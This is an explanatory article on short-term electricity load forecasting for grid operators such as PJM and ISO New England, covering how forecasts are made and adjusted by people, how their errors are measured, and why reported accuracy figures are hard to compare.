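# Machine-learned forecasts of electricity demand for grid scheduling: why day-ahead and hour-ahead forecasts remain coarse

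## What is a load forecast, and which decisions depend on it?

A load forecast estimates how much electric power customers will draw from a grid at some future time. Engineers call this draw "load" and measure it in megawatts (MW), one of which supplies several hundred American homes. Planners use forecasts that reach decades ahead to decide which plants and lines to build. Running the grid requires much shorter forecasts, from a few minutes to about a week ahead. Their main users are system operators, the organisations that balance supply and demand across a region and schedule its power plants. An operator uses a forecast for tomorrow afternoon to decide which plants to start tonight, and it trades power with its neighbours partly on the basis of the same forecast.

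PJM, the largest system operator in the United States, serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to its public guide, *Load Forecasting*. The region's load reached a preliminary record of about 168,000 MW on 2 July 2026, according to David Souder's *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026). Short-term load forecasting was one of the first tasks for which PJM used machine learning.

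### Why supply has to match load

Grid wires store no useful energy, and batteries and reservoirs hold little compared with what customers use in a day. Generation therefore has to equal load plus delivery losses at every moment.

The grid's frequency changes when generation does not match load. Large generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in synchrony across an interconnection (a group of grids that run in step, such as the one covering most of the eastern United States). Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 hertz, or cycles per second, in North America and 50 in Europe and India. If customers draw more power than the plants feed in, the difference comes from the energy stored in the machines' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If load drops below generation, they speed up and the frequency rises. FERC (2020), the US federal energy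 regulator, attributes these frequency changes to the sudden loss of a plant and to changes in load. How far the frequency moves for each megawatt of imbalance depends on which plants are running and at what output.

Small deviations in grid frequency are routine. Governors on the generators raise or lower output within seconds, and slower controls then take over. NERC (2012), which writes North America's reliability standards, divides this work into four overlapping time windows. If frequency falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers to stop the fall. If that fails, plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which worsens the shortage. Governors can draw only on plants that are already running with spare capacity, so operators use the load forecast to make sure that enough of those are running.

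Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so a grid operator must use other sources to cover net load, which is load minus wind and solar output. Load and net load can peak at different times. On 1 September 2026, PJM's load peaked at about 5:30 p.m., but during that month's hot spells the operator also had to use emergency procedures for the hours just after sunset, when solar output falls faster than electricity use, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026). The operator does not meter customers' rooftop panels and sees their output only as lower load, so a load forecast for a spring afternoon depends partly on predicted cloud cover. PJM estimates the rooftop output and subtracts it. Its guide also calls the result "net load", so the term can mean different things in different PJM documents.

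### Plants that need a day's notice

Operators need load forecasts because not every plant can start quickly enough to respond to load as it changes. In its energy market manual, PJM (2025) classes a plant as fast-start if it can be running within an hour of notice and has a minimum run time of an hour or less; combustion turbines, diesels, hydro and batteries count by default. Steam plants take longer because their crews must heat the boiler and heavy turbine slowly enough to keep temperatures even across the metal. Owners of plants whose notification and start-up times together exceed 24 hours must submit binding prices for each of the next seven days so that PJM can call on them early.

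Operators need a day-ahead forecast mainly for unit commitment, the decision to start a plant and keep it running. If an operator commits too little capacity, a cold steam plant cannot start in time to cover an afternoon shortfall, so the operator must rely on fast-starting plants, imports, and payments to customers who use less. If it commits too much, some plants idle, which adds to costs.

### One day in PJM

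PJM forecasts its customers' electricity use hour by hour for the next seven days and updates the forecast every hour, so it starts forecasting a given Wednesday's use on the previous Wednesday.

Bidding in PJM's day-ahead market for Wednesday closes at 11:00 on Tuesday. By then, companies that serve customers have submitted the amounts they want to buy for each hour, plant owners have submitted offers to sell, and traders with neither customers nor plants have placed purely financial bids. PJM's software then searches for the cheapest set of plants that covers the purchases and the required reserves (spare capacity for errors and failures) without overloading a line, and PJM posts the result by 13:30. The schedules are binding, and anyone who departs from them on Wednesday settles the difference at that day's real-time price.

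PJM's day-ahead market clears on the load that buyers bid, not on PJM's own load forecast, as PJM (2023) pointed out in a briefing for its members. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (Hong, Lee and Shi, 2026) describes US day-ahead markets as clearing on forecast demand, but this is true of PJM only in the sense that buyers have to forecast what their own customers will use. PJM's forecast does affect the bids indirectly. Members consult it when they plan their bids, and PJM uses it to cap how much load a company can bid for in each zone. The cap is generally 1.3 times PJM's forecast of the zone's peak, multiplied by the company's recent share of the zone's load.

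Plant owners can revise their offers until 14:15. PJM then uses its own forecast to make a second round of commitments, called the Reliability Assessment and Commitment run. Suppose buyers have bought 136,000 MW for Wednesday's peak hour and PJM expects demand of 140,000 MW. PJM looks for the extra plants that are cheapest to start and hold ready, so that they can supply the other 4,000 MW if its forecast is right.

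*Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) puts this run at 18:00, but that is now only one of several scheduled times. The manual in force since October 2025 starts the main run at 14:15 and sets target times of 9:00, 14:15 and 18:00 for reliability runs, each early enough for a gas plant to order fuel before the next pipeline deadline (11:00, 15:30 and 20:00). Tuesday's 18:00 run is aimed at Wednesday's morning peak. PJM can add more runs whenever its forecast or the state of its plants changes. The 11:00 close has not moved, and the rule revisions that D'Antonio (2026) presented to PJM's members in June, in *M-11 Updates*, leave it unchanged.

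On Wednesday itself, the forecasts cover the next few minutes to the next few hours, a range the industry calls hour-ahead. One program looks two hours ahead and recommends which fast-starting plants to turn on. Every five minutes, another program sets each running plant's output for eight to ten minutes later, a step called dispatch. Dispatch uses a separate PJM load forecast, which has five-minute steps and extends six hours ahead.

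In dangerous weather, scheduling begins days earlier. PJM has more often scheduled plants before the day-ahead market opens since Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, when many plants performed badly. Joel Romero Luna (2026), in *Advanced Scheduling Proposal*, written for PJM's independent market monitor, explains that plants run more reliably if they start before the cold arrives, and that early scheduling lets their owners buy gas while plenty of sellers are still trading, which before a weekend may mean several days ahead. The proposal would replace case-by-case decisions with a tool that minimises cost over several days, using PJM's load forecast as one input. In the version set out in April in *Resource Scheduling Prior to the Day-Ahead Energy Market* (Ciabattoni, 2026), PJM would issue an alert three to seven days ahead. An error in the forecast for day four, which has little effect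 today, could then lead PJM to start too many or too few plants.

### How to measure a miss

Forecasters describe their errors with three numbers, which can lead to different conclusions. The table shows four hours of an invented summer day on a grid about the size of PJM.

| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Actual load (MW) | Forecast minus actual (MW) | Size of miss (% of actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 101,000 | 100,000 | +1,000 | 1.0 |
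| 12:00 | 121,200 | 120,000 | +1,200 | 1.0 |
| 17:00 | 133,000 | 140,000 | −7,000 | 5.0 |
| 21:00 | 126,250 | 125,000 | +1,250 | 1.0 |

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the last column, (1 + 1 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.0%. It does not distinguish over-forecasts from under-forecasts, and it gives the same weight to a percentage point of error at dawn as at the peak.

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, in megawatts. Here it is about 3,640 MW. Squaring gives the bad hour most of the weight. A forecast that missed by 2% in all four hours would have the same MAPE but an RMSE of only about 2,440 MW. To compare grids of different sizes, Hong and colleagues divide RMSE by average load (3.0% in the table). They label the result "MSE (%)", although it includes the square root, so it is worth checking a paper's formula before comparing its numbers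 with those in other papers.

Bias is the average of the signed errors. Here it is −888 MW, which means the forecasts were too low on average. Three of the four were too high, but one hour's large underestimate made the average negative. Bias becomes informative over hundreds of hours, when it reveals a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low that a forecaster can correct.

A small percentage error can also be a large amount of power. Two per cent of a 140,000 MW peak is 2,800 MW, the output of two to three large nuclear reactors. Peaks of about 140,000 MW are ordinary for PJM in hot weather. Load reached 141,533 MW on 2 September 2026, less than PJM had first forecast because storms crossed the region, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Hot Weather Operations Update* (2026). PJM aims to keep its short-term forecasts within 3% of actual use, which allows an error of 4,200 MW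 at a load of 140,000 MW. In PJM's 2023 briefing, each extra degree Fahrenheit on the hottest days added about 2,600 MW of load, more than half that margin.

### Four ways for a forecast to be coarse

In the most obvious sense, a forecast is coarse when its errors are large. Large operators do fairly well on this measure and now miss hourly load by under 2% on average. But a forecast with a small average error can still be coarse if its time steps are long, if it covers a wide area, or if it gives a single number with no range.

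PJM's week-ahead forecast gives the average load for each hour (Anastasio, 2020, *Short-Term Load Forecasting*). If load climbs steadily by 6,000 MW over an hour, even a perfect forecast of the hourly average is 3,000 MW too high at the start and 3,000 MW too low at the end, and power plants still have to follow the climb. PJM makes its five-minute forecast by drawing a smooth curve from the latest measured loads into the hourly forecast, so a few hours out it adds little to the hourly figures.

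The size of a forecast area matters because power lines have limits. PJM forecasts load in ten zones over about 369,000 square miles, so the average zone is about the size of Indiana. If the forecast is 1,000 MW too high in one zone and 1,000 MW too low in another, the errors cancel in the regional total, but the lines between the zones may be unable to carry the difference. During the September 2026 heat, transmission limits kept generation PJM needed from reaching congested zones in Washington, Maryland and Virginia. The method is cruder still within a zone, where the day-ahead market by default divides the load among substations using the proportions from the same hour one week earlier.

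PJM's hourly forecast gives one figure per hour, with no estimate of how wrong it might be. A forecast of 140,000 MW calls for different amounts of spare capacity on a settled day and on a day when thunderstorms may or may not arrive. A quantile forecast would include that information, for example by giving the level that load will stay below nine times in ten. PJM already does something similar for its long-term forecast, which it runs with more than 30 years of past weather to get high and low bands. In the control room, dispatchers do the nearest equivalent by hand. They enter several guesses at how far off the load forecast is, and the software calculates a separate five-minute dispatch for each.

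## How do system operators make the forecast, and what do people add to it?

Software has produced most of the load forecast for decades, and much of that software uses machine learning, though dispatchers still enter some figures by hand. McMenamin and Monforte wrote in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (1998) that electric utilities were beginning to use neural networks (flexible formulas whose many coefficients a computer fits to past data) to forecast hourly load a day ahead. By about 2016, PJM's dispatchers were using a neural network as their basic model for an average day, according to PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*.

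Itron's *A Practitioner's Guide to Short-term Load Forecast Modeling* describes looking up similar past days, regression, and neural networks as the "bread and butter" of the industry. Itron sells forecasting software, and its guide draws on more than 20 years of work with system operators and energy traders in Australia, Europe and North America. The guide treats newer machine-learning tools as a complement to these methods. PJM and ISO New England, the operator for six north-eastern states, each run several models at once, and a person then decides how much to trust each one.

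### Looking up a similar day

The similar-day method assumes that tomorrow's load will resemble the load on a past day that fell at the same point in the week and had similar weather. ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a staff procedure valid until December 2025, describes the operator's version step by step.

The forecaster first sets limits on which past days the software can select. These limits cover the type of day, how far back to search, and how much the temperature may differ, both on average and in any single hour. Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays count as one type, and holidays are another. The software then selects up to five days. If none qualify, the forecaster loosens the limits until at least one does.

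To make a forecast from past days' loads, the forecaster adjusts every hour of each past day for growth in demand since then and for the difference between that day's load and the forecast day's load in the hour before the forecast begins. The forecaster also corrects for differences in temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, wind and rooftop solar output, then takes a weighted sum of the adjusted loads.

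With a grant from ISO New England, Ying Chen, Peter Luh and colleagues (2010), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting: Similar Day-Based Wavelet Neural Networks*, turned the selection step into a formula. They took the past days of the same type from the same time of year, and for each candidate day *i* they calculated

D(i) = |w_f(1) − w_i(1)| + |w_f(2) − w_i(2)| + … + |w_f(24) − w_i(24)|

where w_f(t) is the weather forecast for hour *t* tomorrow and w_i(t) is the weather in the same hour of day *i*. The weather variable is an index of heat and humidity in summer and the wind-chill temperature in other seasons. The day with the smallest D wins. Suppose one candidate was 2 degrees warmer than tomorrow's forecast in every hour, and another matched the forecast exactly until noon and then ran 5 degrees warmer. The first scores 48 and the second 60, so the formula selects the first. It counts a degree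 at 4 a.m. the same as a degree at 4 p.m., although the afternoon degree moves load much more in summer.

On New England data for 2006, the selected similar day's load had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual load. The load from the most recent full day available when the operator forecasts, at about 9 a.m., had a correlation of only 0.67. Part of that gain comes from matching the calendar, since the most recent full day available for forecasting a Monday is a Saturday. Chen and colleagues also found that errors could be large when the similar day's load was the only load the model received, because a day from last July doesn't show how high load will be tonight. They fixed this by also giving the model the load predicted for midnight.

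Similar days are most useful on holidays, which are too rare for other models to learn well. Elizabeth Anastasio, then a PJM meteorologist, said in PJM's account of about 2016 that Thanksgiving "is like no other day of the year" and that PJM's own lookup tool often did best on holidays. In New England, a forecaster can bypass the automatic search, for instance to compare the Sunday before Labor Day only with the same Sunday in earlier years. The method helps little when the weather has no precedent.

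### Regression on temperature and the calendar

A regression writes load as a sum of terms and uses past data to estimate how large each term is. A much simplified version for a single hour of the day might be

load = base + 1,300 × (degrees between 65 and 80 °F) + 2,600 × (degrees above 80 °F) + calendar correction

The two slopes, in MW per degree Fahrenheit, come from PJM's 2023 briefing on its forecasts. The other numbers in this example are invented. At 17:00 on a Wednesday in July, the forecast temperature is 90 °F, the base for that hour is 94,500 MW and the midweek correction is zero. The 15 degrees between 65 and 80 add 1,300 MW each, or 19,500 MW, and the 10 degrees above 80 add 2,600 MW each, or 26,000 MW. The forecast is 94,500 + 19,500 + 26,000 = 140,000 MW. On a Saturday, with a correction of −9,000 MW, it would be 131,000 MW.

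If Wednesday's temperature turns out to be 92 °F, the same formula gives 145,200 MW. The load forecast would be 5,200 MW too low, or 3.6% of actual load, even though the weather forecast was off by only two degrees and every coefficient was right.

A real regression also needs terms for cold weather, since heating raises load too. Load plotted against temperature forms a rough V, which a single straight line cannot fit. Chen and colleagues transformed the temperature so that both arms of the V lay close to one line.

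The harder problem is that the analyst has to decide in advance which effects depend on which. In the formula above, ten hot degrees add 26,000 MW on a Saturday, the same as on a Wednesday, although most offices are closed on Saturday. The analyst can add terms for hot weekends, for humid heat, and for the third hot day in a row, when walls and roofs have warmed through, but somebody has to think of each one.

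### The small neural network

A neural network can pick up many of these combinations from the data without anybody specifying them. Forecasters trained in statistics sometimes find the vocabulary off-putting, so McMenamin and Monforte, in *Using Neural Networks for Day-Ahead Forecasting*, write a small one out as an ordinary equation. With three inputs (X₁, X₂ and X₃, say temperature, humidity and the time of sunset) and two "nodes", it is

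load = B₀ + B₁ × H₁ + B₂ × H₂

H₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Z₁)), where Z₁ = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + a₃X₃

H₂ has the same form with its own coefficients, for 11 in all. Each node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The node's output stays near 0 under most conditions and rises towards 1 under particular ones, such as hot and humid afternoons.

The bend lets one input change the effect of another. Suppose a node can add up to 30,000 MW and has Z = 0.2 × (temperature − 85) + 0.1 × (dew point − 65), in degrees Fahrenheit, where dew point is a measure of humidity. On a 70-degree day, raising the dew point from 55 to 65 moves Z from −4 to −3 and adds about 880 MW. On a 90-degree day, the same change moves Z from 0 to 1 and adds about 6,930 MW. The same rise in dew point therefore adds nearly eight times as much on the hotter day, as it should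 when air conditioners are running, without anyone having to write a separate term for humid heat.

Engineers call fitting the coefficients training. The computer starts with random values, calculates the forecasts for every past hour, measures the errors, adjusts the coefficients to reduce them, and repeats until the improvement stops. On McMenamin and Monforte's data this usually took fewer than 100 rounds. But the process can stop at values that are better than any similar ones without being the best overall. McMenamin and Monforte cite an estimate of about 10¹⁹ such stopping points for a network with five nodes and 35 coefficients. They therefore trained from 20 random starts and chose among the results partly by the error on data kept out of training.

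When an operator retrains a network starting from its existing coefficients, the coefficients usually change only a little, so new data influence the model less than the original training data did. To give the new data equal influence, the operator has to repeat the whole search for coefficients.

McMenamin and Monforte tested their neural networks on the hourly load of one utility in the American Midwest in 1995 and 1996. One network forecast the day's total energy, which varies more smoothly than the load in any single hour, and 24 others, one for each hour, shaped that total into a curve. All the methods they tried worked well, but the networks forecast better than the regressions, even after considerable work on the regressions' special terms. The test was narrow, covering one utility over two years, and Itron, which publishes the paper, sells this kind of model.

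ISO New England still uses a design with one neural network for daily energy and 24 for the hours. *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast*, by Joseph Roberts, a forecasting analyst at the operator, describes an experimental range forecast with three load models, each with its own set of 25 networks (Roberts, March 2026). The operator's 2025 long-term forecast used the same arrangement, with linear regressions alongside the networks.

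Chen and colleagues split the load curve into two components. The smooth component followed the daily rise and fall, between about 14,500 and 29,000 MW on New England's peak days of August 2006, and the jagged one contained quick movements of up to 400 MW in either direction. They trained a separate network on each component and added the two results. Earlier methods had treated the jagged component as noise, but the network could partly predict it if it also received rainfall data. These networks are much smaller than the learned models that researchers now propose, and they can run every hour on ordinary computers.

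### From several models to one forecast

According to a PJM account from about 2016, a dispatcher plotted the forecasts of eight models on one chart before deciding whether to raise or lower the forecast load. PJM was then still working on combining the forecasts of three weather companies into one. By its 2023 briefing, PJM did this routinely and weighted each company's forecast by the company's recent performance.

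The 2023 briefing lists 15 models of eight kinds. Of the four kinds that are neural networks, one uses temperature, another uses an index that includes humidity, and two are set up for sudden weather changes. Two other kinds search for similar past days, and in one of these the dispatcher chooses from a list of candidates. The remaining two kinds are blends. PJM expects different models to do well on ordinary days, on holidays, in extreme temperatures and in high wind, so part of the dispatcher's skill is recognising which kind of day is coming.

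For each hourly update, the software gathers new load readings, weather data and estimates of rooftop solar output, and runs the models. Dispatchers then change the forecasts for the current day and the next "based on experience and judgement", as Anastasio put it in 2020. She also described a daily check called a backcast, in which PJM reruns the models with the weather that actually occurred. If the rerun matches actual load, the weather forecast caused the error; otherwise, the cause was the load model or customers' behavior. In 2023 PJM's forecasting team reviewed the errors every day and published a written explanation every month, as it still does.

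In New England, a forecaster issues a first forecast by 5:30 a.m. and a second by 9:30 a.m., each covering that day and the next six. Under the 2023 procedure, the forecaster starts with weather forecasts from several companies, and a daily report gives each company's accuracy over the past seven days. If the forecasts disagree widely, the forecaster compares them with those from the National Weather Service and even the media. The forecaster makes the same checks on forecasts of rooftop solar output, which arrive separately for each of the region's eight zones.

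The weather data have become more detailed. For years, ISO New England's forecasters relied on hourly readings from eight cities. The operator's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023) reported the decision to add 15 more, and Roberts confirms that the forecasting models now use 23. More stations make it easier to detect a sea breeze that cools Boston but not Hartford, although the main product is still one load curve for the whole region.

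Once the weather forecast is settled, one command runs the models. Some of the neural networks are "fast" learners, which give more weight to the last two days of load and weather. Others are "regular" learners, which weight recent days equally, so the two kinds can produce different forecasts just after the weather changes. The results also include the similar-day forecast and any outside forecasts.

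The forecaster then blends the forecasts into one curve. Each model has a default weight, which the forecaster lowers if the model has diverged from the others or is responding badly to changing weather, and raises if conditions are steady and the model has been accurate. Giving the previous forecast a weight of 1 and every model a weight of 0 keeps the previous forecast. The forecaster compares the result with the previous day's forecast, looks for the cause of any big difference, and makes manual changes for any of the seven days. An off-shift forecaster or another analyst reviews the work daily.

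After publication, the forecaster keeps comparing the forecast with actual load. The procedure calls for an update if the gap exceeds 400 MW and seems likely to persist, or if the weather forecast has changed significantly. New England's load peaked at 26,600 MW in 2025, according to the *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026), an annual review by Potomac Economics, ISO-NE's external market monitor. The threshold is about 1.5% of that peak, but about 3% of load on a mild night, when load can be half the peak.

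People choose the weather forecast and the similar past days, set each model's weight, and edit the finished curve. Cutting a model's weight from a half to zero may change the forecast as much as editing the curve, although only the edit looks like an override.

### Why people change the forecast

Holidays are the simplest reason for people to adjust the forecast. A network trained on three years of demand has data from only three Thanksgivings, each with different weather. Daylight saving time changes cause a similar but smaller problem, and PJM lists both among its causes of forecast error.

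Storms make demand harder to forecast. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, list eight days in June 2026 on which PJM's forecast, made at 18:00 the day before, missed the peak by more than 3%. They attribute every miss to the weather. On 10 June early heat pushed load up, but thunderstorms later cut demand in the east of the region and around Chicago, so the peak came earlier than forecast. On 18 June the whole region was much cooler than expected, and the peak forecast was 7.47% too high. On 23 June thunderstorms hit the east much harder than forecast.

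A dispatcher who sees a line of storms on the radar at noon can lower the forecast for 17:00 before the models do. That helps the hour-ahead forecast, but it comes too late for slow-starting plants, because PJM decided the day before which of them to run. Overnight, the dispatcher has to rely on the same uncertain weather forecasts as the models, and it is less clear that experience helps much.

Closures may be announced long before the load changes. If a governor tells offices and schools to close tomorrow, a model that receives only weather, calendar and past load cannot take that into account, but a person can. Under ISO New England's procedure, the forecaster must consider "any significant special societal factors" and use judgement to decide the size of the change. That judgement can also fall short. According to RTO Insider, PJM overestimated load in the winter storm of late January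 2026 even though its dispatchers were free to lower the forecast.

Fear of a shortage can lead the operator on shift to enter a forecast higher than the load they expect, because they answer for a shortage far more publicly than for the cost of running a few plants at a loss.

The load may not be an operator's main worry. PJM's pricing software recorded eight reserve shortages in June 2026, each lasting one five-minute interval, and Smith and Kimmel attributed none of them to the load forecast. The causes were a plant failure that coincided with a large change in trade with neighbouring regions, an unexpected loss of generation, and a sunset when solar output fell faster than steam plants could replace it. An operator who expects this kind of trouble may want more plants running, and raising the load figure in the scheduling software is a quick way to get them, regardless of how much electricity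 customers are about to use.

In a load adjustment, or load bias, operators add megawatts to or subtract them from the load that the scheduling software must serve over the next few minutes or hours. This is separate from editing the published forecast. Most of the published evidence on whether human changes help concerns these real-time adjustments.

### Do the changes help?

The most detailed study is in the External Market Monitor's June 2026 review of New England. It examined Real-Time Unit Commitment, a tool that runs every 15 minutes, usually looks 85 minutes ahead and decides which fast-starting plants to turn on. If it forecasts higher prices than the separate dispatch tool later calculates, it has probably started plants that were not worth starting. The monitor found that it regularly overestimated prices around the evening peak. In the hour ending at 18:00, its prices for the two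 nearest look-ahead periods exceeded dispatch prices by as much as $50 per MWh on average.

To find out why, the monitor scored each input by how much it pushed the two tools apart:

score = (net injection in commitment tool − net injection in dispatch) × (price in commitment tool − price in dispatch)

Net injection is power fed into the grid, so load counts as negative. In the monitor's example, the load forecast in the commitment tool is 100 MW lower than the load in dispatch, and the price is $50 instead of $70. The load forecast scores +100 × (−20) = −2,000, which is negative because it widened the gap between the two prices. An expensive plant that supplies the missing 100 MW in dispatch scores −100 × (−20) = +2,000, because it narrowed the gap. Operators' adjustments are scored the same way. If an operator adds 300 MW of load in the commitment tool but not in dispatch, and the expected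 price is $40 too high, the adjustment scores −300 × 40 = −12,000.

The monitor applied this to operators' load adjustments, the demand forecast after subtracting rooftop solar, scheduled imports and exports, and the forecast for large wind and solar plants for all of 2025. It used four look-ahead periods, from under 15 minutes to an hour.

| | Two nearest look-ahead periods | Two later look-ahead periods |
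|---|---|---|
| Input that did most to widen the price gap | Operator load adjustments | Demand forecast error |
| Evening-peak intervals in which the adjustments in the two tools differed by more than 300 MW | Nearly 10% | 2% |
| Direction of the difference | Tended to be higher in the commitment tool | Tended to be lower in the commitment tool |

The adjustments caused the most trouble between 16:00 and 21:00. Operators applied the same adjustment in both tools in only 18 to 23% of intervals during those hours, and the typical price gap was close to zero when they did. The gap was largest when the adjustments differed most. Most of New England's fast-starting plants can be running within ten minutes, so a large upward adjustment in the nearest period can turn them on almost at once. The monitor concluded that large adjustments led the tool to start plants too early or too often, and that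 more measured and consistent adjustments would reduce this.

That is good evidence that operators' adjustments often don't match dispatch, but it doesn't show that the adjustments made the load forecast worse. The monitor judged them against the dispatch tool, which contains operator adjustments of its own, and never compared either tool's load with what customers went on to use. If an operator rightly expects 300 MW more load but enters it in only one of the two tools, the score will still be poor.

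The tools' prices also differ for a technical reason unrelated to operators. Dispatch assumes that plants have 15 minutes to change their output, while the commitment tool assumes 10 in its nearest period. Dispatch therefore has more supply available and produces lower prices even when load is identical in both. The score multiplies an operator's megawatts by the whole price gap, so some of the gap from this mismatch counts against the operators.

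Even with those reservations, the adjustments do not appear to have been well judged. If they had anticipated real increases in load, they should, on average, have brought expected prices closer to dispatch prices. In the evening, however, they coincided with expected prices that were too high, hour after hour. The adjustments look more like insurance against shortages than forecasts. The study does not measure the benefit of that insurance, which would require estimating how often shortages would have occurred without the extra plants.

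The pattern is similar in California, where the operator, CAISO, calls these adjustments "imbalance conformance". From 2023 to 2025, CAISO's operators adjusted load by more in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets than in the five-minute market during the hours of highest net load, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). They asked for extra supply in advance, then dropped part of the request in the five-minute market. One reason to act early is that the market last optimises most of California's import schedules in the hour-ahead process, according to the department's *2025 Q4 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), so an operator who waits for the five-minute market has fewer imports to call on.

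In most of the other grids that share California's real-time market, operators made much larger adjustments in the five-minute market than in the 15-minute one. The exceptions were CAISO and the federal Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest. Operators who adjust mainly at the last moment are probably responding to an imbalance they can already see, rather than building up a cushion an hour ahead. CAISO's cushion also changes over time, and its adjustments over the net load peak fell in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Q4 2025 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

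None of this measures the forecaster's contribution to the day-ahead curve. PJM's monthly error figures don't either, because they are calculated from the forecast after dispatchers have changed it. A fair test would save the models' forecast before and after human changes and compare both versions with the metered load for the same hour. Comparing days with and without changes would be misleading, because people intervene mostly on difficult days, when the models would have done badly anyway.

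New England's procedure supplies most of what such a test needs. Its software gives each model a default weight, so the blend with default weights can stand in for the forecast without a forecaster. The operator also scores every model daily. The comparison could then be split by the reason for the change, because a forecaster might well be more accurate than the models on the day before Labor Day but less accurate on an ordinary Tuesday in October. Changes made to guard against shortage would need to be judged separately, by whether the extra plants were worth their cost, since deliberately adding 300 MW will usually make the MAPE worse.

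## How accurate are the forecasts, and in what sense are they coarse?

PJM measures the accuracy of its load forecast using the version in force at 18:00 the evening before, including dispatchers' changes. The table shows three months of 2026 from the monthly reports by Smith and Kimmel. The last column, calculated from their figures, averages only the days when the forecast missed the peak by 3% or less.

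| Month | Average error, all hours | Average error at the daily peak | Days with a peak miss over 3% | Average peak error on the other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1.76% | 1.71% | 4 of 28 | about 1.4% |
| April | 1.44% | 1.33% | 2 of 30 | about 1.2% |
| June | 1.63% | 2.09% | 8 of 30 | about 1.1% |

The error over all hours stayed under 2%. The peak error was more than 50% higher in June than in April because of eight bad days, which account for about 60% of June's total peak error. On ordinary days, PJM's forecasts were slightly more accurate in June than in April.

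On the worst day, 18 June, the forecast was 7.47% too high at the peak, which would be about 9,000 MW on a peak of 120,000 MW. The worst underestimate was 6.00%, on 10 June. The forecast for 18 June was much closer outside the peak, and Smith and Kimmel put the error over the whole day at 2.81%. An operator can therefore report an average error of 1.63% for a month in which it missed its own 3% target at the peak on more than a quarter of the days.

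### Figures from other operators

Day-ahead forecasts for California's day-ahead market had an average error of about 2.3% from 1 May to late July 2026, according to CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026). That figure covers several grids because the market now includes areas outside California, such as those of PacifiCorp, a utility that serves parts of six western states.

Forecasts look more accurate in mild weather. CAISO's day-ahead error was low in the summer of 2025, and CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2025) attributes this partly to cool temperatures and low load. The summer peak was 44,434 MW, compared with a record of about 52,000 MW in 2022. Forecasting was harder in some neighbouring areas, where a few high-load days drove the error: one in PacifiCorp's eastern area, three in the New Mexico utility PNM's area and four in a federal power agency's area in the desert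 Southwest. PJM's June results show the same pattern.

ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview July 2026* (2026) sets a goal of 4,000 MW for the average day-ahead error in net load in Texas, about 4.4% of that month's peak of 91,134 MW. That error includes the errors in the wind and solar forecasts, so the goal doesn't show that Texas forecasts load worse than PJM does.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

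Operators score forecasts from different times of day. PJM uses its 18:00 forecast, and MISO, which runs the grid in parts of 15 central states, uses its 14:00 forecast. CAISO posts its final day-ahead forecast at 9:00. For a peak at 18:00 the next day, those forecasts have lead times of 24, 28 and 33 hours, so PJM has an advantage in any comparison. PJM's published accuracy is also for a forecast about four to seven hours newer than the ones behind most of its commitments, because its bidding closes at 11:00 and its main reliability run starts at 14:15.

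Rooftop solar lowers the metered load that operators divide by when they calculate percentage error, so the same miss in megawatts becomes a larger percentage. New England's lowest load in June 2026, 7,721 MW, came in the hour before noon on 2 June, when customers' own panels were covering much of what they used. A miss of 400 MW is 5.2% of that load, but only 1.8% of the month's peak. CAISO tells readers of its charts to expect higher percentage errors as rooftop panels reduce midday load, even if the misses in megawatts stay the same. New York's operator, NYISO, also calculates a "gross load", which its *Operations Performance Metrics Monthly Report* (2025) defines as metered load plus the estimated output of rooftop panels. An operator that measured its errors against gross load would report a smaller percentage for the same miss.

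Demand response, in which customers cut their use at the operator's request, can make an accurate forecast look inaccurate. Suppose the forecast is 50,000 MW, the operator calls for a cut of 1,000 MW, and load comes in at 49,000 MW. The error is 2.0% if the operator compares the forecast with actual load, and zero if it first adds the cut back to actual load. For the other grids in its real-time market, CAISO adjusts the forecast instead. Its older process always included demand-response events of at least 5% of forecast demand, and included smaller ones only if CAISO's forecasters judged that this would improve accuracy. A new automated service includes every event by default.

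Even the actual load is uncertain, because it depends on how it is measured. George (2026), in *System & Market Operations Report*, gives two figures for New England's average load in June 2026: 13,034 MW from the control room's live readings and 13,783 MW from the billing meters, which also capture small generators that the live readings miss. The gap is more than 5%, about three times PJM's average forecast error. An operator has to use one measure consistently, and nobody should rank operators' published figures against each other if they are based on different measures.

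### Lead time and size

Demand forecasts become less accurate with lead time, mostly because weather forecasts do too. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, tested five forecasting models on MISO data, issuing each forecast at 14:00 and scoring it on the 24 hours of the following day. Every model's average error grew through the day and fell only late in the evening, when demand is steadier.

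Later forecasts are usually more accurate, but not always. On the morning of 11 June 2026, New England's operator expected a peak of 21,500 MW. Before noon it raised the forecast to 22,150 MW because the day was turning out hotter and more humid than expected. Several plants had also failed, so the operator started two more and declared an alert. Load peaked at 21,145 MW, so the morning forecast was 1.7% too high and the updated one was 4.8% too high.

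NYISO charts its hour-ahead error every month beside its day-ahead error, and CAISO charts the error of forecasts made 60 minutes ahead for each grid in its real-time market. NYISO's hour-ahead measure compares the average forecast for an hour with the average load in that hour, so a forecast that is too high at the start of the hour and too low at the end can still show little error.

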